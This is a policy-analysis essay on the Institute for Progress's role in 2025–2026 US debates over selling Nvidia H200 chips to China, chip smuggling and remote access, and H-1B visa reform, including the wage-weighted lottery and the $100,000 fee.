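Alec Stapp called Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China a "massive own goal", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. In January 2026 BIS began judging applications for H200 exports one by one. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) also lists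 requirements that an independent American laboratory test the chips and that Chinese buyers screen their own customers. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the EA Forum. In the calculation above, selling that many would leave the United States with a lead of just under 6x, larger than in IFP's mildest scenario.

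Congress was less keen on chip sales than the White House. Axios reported in *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 on January 21 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries and would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years. ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, agreed with a post claiming that the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

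The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the department pressed ahead, with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushing staff to approve sales faster. From December 2025 through May 2026, the department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

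Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of Nvidia H200s to China were still negligible in July. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

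IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in bulk because China had nothing as good and had not restricted them. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) noted that the companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. But IFP did not foresee that Beijing would hold back so many of those orders. If IFP's other inputs were right, the American lead in new compute has so far stayed much nearer to 10x than to 4x.

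### Smuggling, remote access and the Nvidia affair

IFP based its smuggling figure on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that 140,000 AI chips entered China illegally in 2024. IFP pointed to the proposed Chip Security Act as a model for stronger enforcement. The bill would make companies check where their exported chips are. One way is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that it had advanced the bill.

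Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay legally in another country. In 2009 BIS decided that export controls did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Interest in this gap grew suddenly in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that buys Nvidia chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an investigation into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on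 sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China, though those claims remain allegations.

BIS released a new rule on November 16, four days after the resignation, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand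 and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies, and formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing system designed by the Biden administration.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called this the first policy response to the scandal. But in January Congress was already interested in restricting remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. IFP's two papers on chip sales had not proposed a similar rule.

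On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Selling to allies

IFP does not oppose chip exports in general. In March 2026 it published *America's AI Exports Program*, which makes recommendations for the Trump administration's effort to sell American AI technology abroad. Its paper on Hoppers connects chip sales to China with American sales elsewhere. Hopper and Blackwell chips use the same scarce memory and packaging, so selling chips to China can leave fewer for allies. Chinese cloud companies with enough American chips could also win customers from American ones in other countries.

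The two aims can conflict, because any chip sold to a friendly country might be smuggled onward or rented to a Chinese company. The November rule deals with this by favouring American companies in the five newly restricted countries. IFP has also looked for a technical solution. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, part of the Launch Sequence, is about building checks into AI hardware that limit misuse while protecting users' privacy. If such checks worked, Washington could allow more exports with less risk.

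### The case against controls

Huang argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* describes another argument for sales to China, that they bring in money American companies can spend on their next generation of chips. How much a ban costs Nvidia depends on supply. If memory and packaging are scarce, Nvidia can use the same capacity to make chips for other customers and loses little. If production can expand, the ban costs it revenue, but selling to China would not take chips from Americans. IFP modelled how both cases would affect compute, but neither of its papers estimates how much the lost revenue would hurt American research.

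A second argument is that a ban helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) pointed to Beijing's ban on buying Nvidia products, imposed just after Washington allowed H20 sales again. If Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, an American ban furthers that goal. Some advocates of sales also hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

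IFP replied that controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from making enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and that Beijing will guarantee demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington does. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar case. IFP conceded that a complete ban might push expert developers such as DeepSeek to improve Huawei's unreliable software, but noted that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei.

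Events in 2026 mostly support IFP on this point. Washington allowed H200 sales to China, and Beijing protected its own chipmakers anyway. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market. Chinese companies had few other chips to buy, so their growing share does not prove that China makes many.

Critics also doubt that the government can enforce the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* warned that strict limits might not work while shutting American suppliers out of the largest market. That argument relied partly on the belief that AI progress had levelled off, which proved wrong. The worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, since smuggling alone halves the American lead in IFP's own figures.

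Supporters answer that leaky controls are better than none. After a classified briefing in April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen said the controls had strengthened the American advantage and that the government should close the loopholes, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). Both men favour tight controls, and the evidence they heard is secret.

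Phillips-Robins and Tan suggested a compromise. They assumed the administration would sell chips to China, but wanted it to protect America's lead in total compute instead of just keeping China one generation behind. This is close to how IFP measures the problem, but the compromise would allow some sales that IFP opposed.

### Who used IFP's figures

IFP opposed selling the H200 to China and lost in December 2025, but it may have influenced the earlier decision on the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip. Trump said in August that he might allow such a chip to be sold to China. On October 25, IFP published its paper opposing the idea, and Trump rejected the sale in November. The timing is consistent with IFP having had some influence, but no official is known to have credited it, and many others opposed the sale.

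Other analysts used IFP's numbers. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* used IFP's figures for Chinese production to show that 900,000 H200s would equal about two years of China's output. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) repeated IFP's estimates of the shrinking American lead. No evidence has emerged that Congress or the administration used the numbers in a similar way, although IFP had contacts in Congress and testified to the House science committee in April 2025 on the lessons of DeepSeek.

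IFP was also one of many organisations in the debate. Smith (2025), in *Don't Feed the Beast*, opposed H200 sales for the Heritage Foundation, and American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) opposed all exports of advanced AI chips to China. As conservative organisations, both probably found it easier to get a Republican White House to listen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued, as IFP did, that the number of chips China could buy mattered far more than which ones. IFP's most distinctive contribution was its estimate of how much compute the United States would lose relative to China at different levels of sales.

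## High-skilled immigration

Open Philanthropy named immigration policy in its first grant to IFP, in October 2021, more than two years before IFP published its first papers on compute, so the grants are easier to connect to IFP's work on visas than to its work on data centres or chips.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained several measures that IFP favoured, though others had proposed some of them first. President Trump replaced the lottery for the main work visa, as IFP had urged, but chose a method that IFP opposed.

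### The case for foreign talent

Chip factories and AI companies need people with advanced technical training, many of whom are foreign. In 2022 Jeremy Neufeld, who now directs IFP's immigration work, argued for pairing public funding for American chip factories with reforms to admit more foreign engineers. IFP also cites a 2020 finding by Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot that 70% of the immigrant founders of top American AI start-ups first came to the country as students. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Open Philanthropy grantee, published the finding.

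Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) used government records to track foreign students after graduation. From 2018 to 2022, about 226,000 a year completed American degrees. Roughly 55,000 of each year's graduates moved on to an H-1B work visa, and about 23,000 eventually got a green card (permanent residence) through their work. Clemens and his coauthors also cite research that skilled immigrants who came as students file patents at 2.8 times the rate of those who came on work visas. Part of that gap may reflect who goes to graduate school.

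### The visa routes and who can change them

The H-1B is a visa for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Congress limits new H-1Bs for most employers to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with American master's degrees or doctorates. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt. Companies ask for far more visas than the limit allows, so until 2026 the government chose among their candidates at random.

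| Route | What it does | What IFP wanted | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Lets skilled workers stay for up to six years | Selection by pay | The executive, though critics say only Congress can; Congress sets the cap |
| O-1A | Admits people of "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science and business, without a cap | Broader eligibility | The executive, through guidance |
| Optional Practical Training | Lets foreign students work for a year after graduating, or three in technical fields | A longer period | The executive, through regulation |
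| Schedule A | Lists shortage occupations, for which employers can sponsor a green card without first trying to recruit Americans | Updates based on labour-market data | The executive, through regulation; Congress sets the number of green cards |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) put much of its effort into changes to immigration policy that the executive branch could make without Congress. On its team page, it contrasts comprehensive reform in Congress with "clarifying executive actions on underleveraged visa pathways". Executive actions are quicker than legislation, but the next president can undo them more easily.

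### Biden's AI order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its immigration section directed the Department of Homeland Security to clarify how AI experts could qualify for O-1A visas and green cards, and to continue modernising the H-1B. The State Department was to speed up visas and consider revising its "skills list", which requires some exchange visitors to return home for two years. The Labor Department had 45 days to ask the public which AI and other technical jobs belonged on Schedule A.

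The Labor Department asked the question in December 2023 but had not changed its list when Biden left office. The State Department revised its skills list in December 2024, dropping China and India. Homeland Security finished its main H-1B rule the same month and issued new O-1A guidance in January 2025. It had already changed the H-1B lottery in February 2024 so that having several job offers no longer improved a worker's chances. However, the department had proposed its H-1B changes a week before Biden signed the order, so the order cannot have prompted them.

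Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended its instructions to agencies but did not cancel the rules they had already issued. The lottery change stayed in effect, and Trump's own H-1B rule kept it.

IFP had some connection to this work. By 2022, Neufeld was calling for wider O-1 eligibility, and Amy Nice had worked on the international science workforce in Biden's White House before she joined IFP. But in 2021 a federal commission on AI had already recommended opening up the O-1, and the administration first broadened its O-1A guidance for scientists in January 2022, the month IFP launched. No official is known to have credited IFP with the order's immigration section, and much of it would probably have happened without IFP.

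### Replacing the H-1B lottery

IFP's disagreement with the Trump administration is much better documented. On September 24, 2025, Homeland Security proposed to weight the H-1B lottery by wage level. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area, at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay. An applicant whose salary reaches the top level would get four entries, and an applicant at the bottom level would get one.

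Suppose an acupuncturist in southern Ohio is offered $70,000 and a chip engineer in Phoenix is offered $130,000. The top wage level for acupuncturists there starts at $65,603, so the acupuncturist gets four lottery entries. The second level for computer hardware engineers in Phoenix starts at $130,874, so the engineer gets only one. If the government had instead ranked applicants by salary in 2024, nobody earning less than $130,000 would have won a visa, according to IFP's simulation, so the engineer would just have qualified and the acupuncturist would not.

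Wage levels mainly measure seniority within an occupation. The Institute for Progress' *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025), which Neufeld published on the day of the proposal, argued that it would help large IT outsourcing companies such as Infosys and Tata, which tend to register mid-career workers in lower-paid occupations. New graduates of American universities earn more on average but start at the bottom of better-paid occupations.

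In a formal comment that October, the Institute for Progress (2025) simulated several methods on applications from fiscal years 2021 to 2024, using records Bloomberg obtained through a lawsuit.

| Method | Median salary | Visas a year to large outsourcers | Visas a year to former students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lottery | $92,000 | 12,300 | 43,000 |
| Lottery weighted by wage level | $95,000 | 13,500 | 40,100 |
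| Lottery weighted by salary | $103,000 | 10,300 | 43,200 |
| Lottery weighted by salary, adjusted for local prices and age | $100,000 | 9,300 | 48,200 |
| Ranking by salary | $140,000 | 4,800 | 46,200 |

IFP's best-known comparison was that the government's rule would raise the median salary by 3%, while ranking applicants by salary would raise it by 52%. Most of that difference comes from abolishing the lottery, not from using salaries in place of wage levels. Keeping the lottery but weighting it by salary would raise the median by 12%.

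The 3% may also be too low. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) found that the new weighting alone would raise the median by about 11% for the 2024 applicants. One likely reason for the gap is that IFP's data used the wage level each employer had certified on an earlier form, while the rule uses the highest level that the salary reaches. Employers paying far above the minimum did not need to certify a higher level. The OpenAI researcher in Neufeld's example, at Level II on $280,000, might therefore have counted as Level III or IV under the rule.

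Clemens and his co-authors estimated that the rule could cost the economy $72–145 billion a year within a decade, assuming it reduced the number of foreign technical graduates by a tenth. This estimate is probably too high, because it treats the skilled workforce as 1.9% smaller throughout the ten years, though it would take many years of smaller graduating classes to shrink it that much. It also doesn't subtract the contributions of the workers who would get the visas instead, although the authors acknowledge that these workers would offset some of the loss.

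The Department of Homeland Security adopted its proposal unchanged in *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), published on December 29. It acknowledged comments citing the 3% and 52% figures, without naming IFP, and replied that choosing purely by salary would unfairly favour some professions and expensive cities. This is a fair objection to a ranking, but much weaker against a salary-weighted lottery, which would give everyone some chance. The department rejected adjustments for age and local prices as too complicated.

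The rule's legality is disputed. The law requires visas to be issued in the order employers file petitions, and in 2019 the department said that choosing by criteria such as salary would require Congress to act. It now argues that the law doesn't specify what to do when too many petitions arrive at once. IFP's preferred method would depend on much the same argument.

The first weighted lottery took place in 2026. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600. Of those selected, 71.5% had American advanced degrees, up from 57% the year before, and 17.7% were at the lowest wage level. EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026) reports 759 registrations from Infosys and 284 from Tata.

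These results look better for American-trained graduates and worse for outsourcers than IFP had forecast. IFP's analysis of the rule may still have been right, because it assumed an unchanged pool of applicants, and the new fee for workers from abroad changed that pool. Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that the fee and the weighting together would raise former students' share of the visas from 43% to about 50%.

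IFP's arguments were clearly heard, but it did not get the outcome it wanted. It also deserves little credit for the end of the random lottery, since the first Trump administration had proposed selection by wage level in 2020, before IFP existed. Others made the same case against the rule, including the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, which found that wage levels were a poor guide to salaries and that outsourcers would gain.

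### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, Trump announced that employers would have to pay $100,000 for new H-1B workers. The government later explained that the fee applied only to people outside the United States, so most foreign students already in the country were exempt. Neufeld warned that multinationals could avoid the fee by bringing staff in on L visas, which are for transfers within a company, and switching them to H-1Bs later. Smaller companies can't do this. The economist Britta Glennon told Fortune (2026) that start-ups which miss out on H-1B workers are less likely to patent or to reach a successful sale or stock-market listing.

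The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* covers the court challenges to the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused to revive it in July (Chowdhury, 2026, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*). Trump still extended it for another year in September. Later that month, a judge in California ruled that the agencies had not followed the required procedure, and Homeland Security suspended the fee.

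The administration is trying again with a regulation. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, including those for students already in the country. The proposal had not become final by late November and will probably face lawsuits too.

Institute for Progress' *Survey of Companies and Universities on $100K Duty* (2026) asked employers about a fee on all new H-1B workers. The median respondent who gave a figure expected to file 92.5% fewer petitions. But only 16 organisations replied, and they had an interest in predicting a large effect. Seven were universities, which the new proposal would mostly spare. Among companies, the median expected drop was 77.5%. Penn Wharton Budget Model projected a smaller effect from the original fee, with employers dropping 44% to 70% of the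 applications it covered.

### Pay, training and security

The most common objection to the H-1B is that companies use it to hire cheaper workers. Borjas (2026) found that H-1B workers earn 16% less on average than comparable Americans. According to the Hoover Institution, economists fiercely dispute the size of this gap. It cites IFP's finding that 53.6% of H-1B workers earn less than the median for Americans with the same education, experience, occupation and location. About half would fall below the median even if they earned exactly what those Americans did, so IFP's figure suggests a much smaller pay gap than Borjas's.

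Both findings concern averages, so some employers may underpay badly even if most don't. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labour unions, wants the minimum wage for H-1B jobs set at the local median for the occupation. The Labor Department has proposed raising the minimum from about the 17th percentile to the 34th, and raising the other three wage levels too. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress (2026) told the White House's regulatory office that the department's method for setting wage levels was fundamentally flawed. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reported in November that the rule had gone to the White House for review.

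Critics also argue that companies would train more Americans if they couldn't hire abroad. Homeland Security suggested that employers who lose in the lottery could hire recent American graduates. In IFP's survey, 12 of the 16 organisations expected many of the jobs to stay unfilled in the United States, though a survey of employers is weak evidence of what they would do. Glennon noted that multinationals can open offices in Vancouver or Toronto instead. Clemens and his co-authors add that foreign scientists make Americans more productive and inventive, which benefits the country but may not help an American who was competing for the same job.

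The security objection is that foreign workers might pass American technology to their own governments. To reduce that risk at AI data centres, IFP wanted intelligence agencies to help screen staff. On immigration, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice stress the opposite risk, that the country will lose scientists its defence depends on. This is a good reason to let most of these scientists stay, but it leaves open how to identify the few who might be spies.

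Trump's proclamation introducing the fee also described some abuse of the H-1B as a national security threat. Yet the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that the fee and the new lottery together would slightly raise China's share of the visas, because most Chinese applicants are already in the United States and so don't have to pay it.
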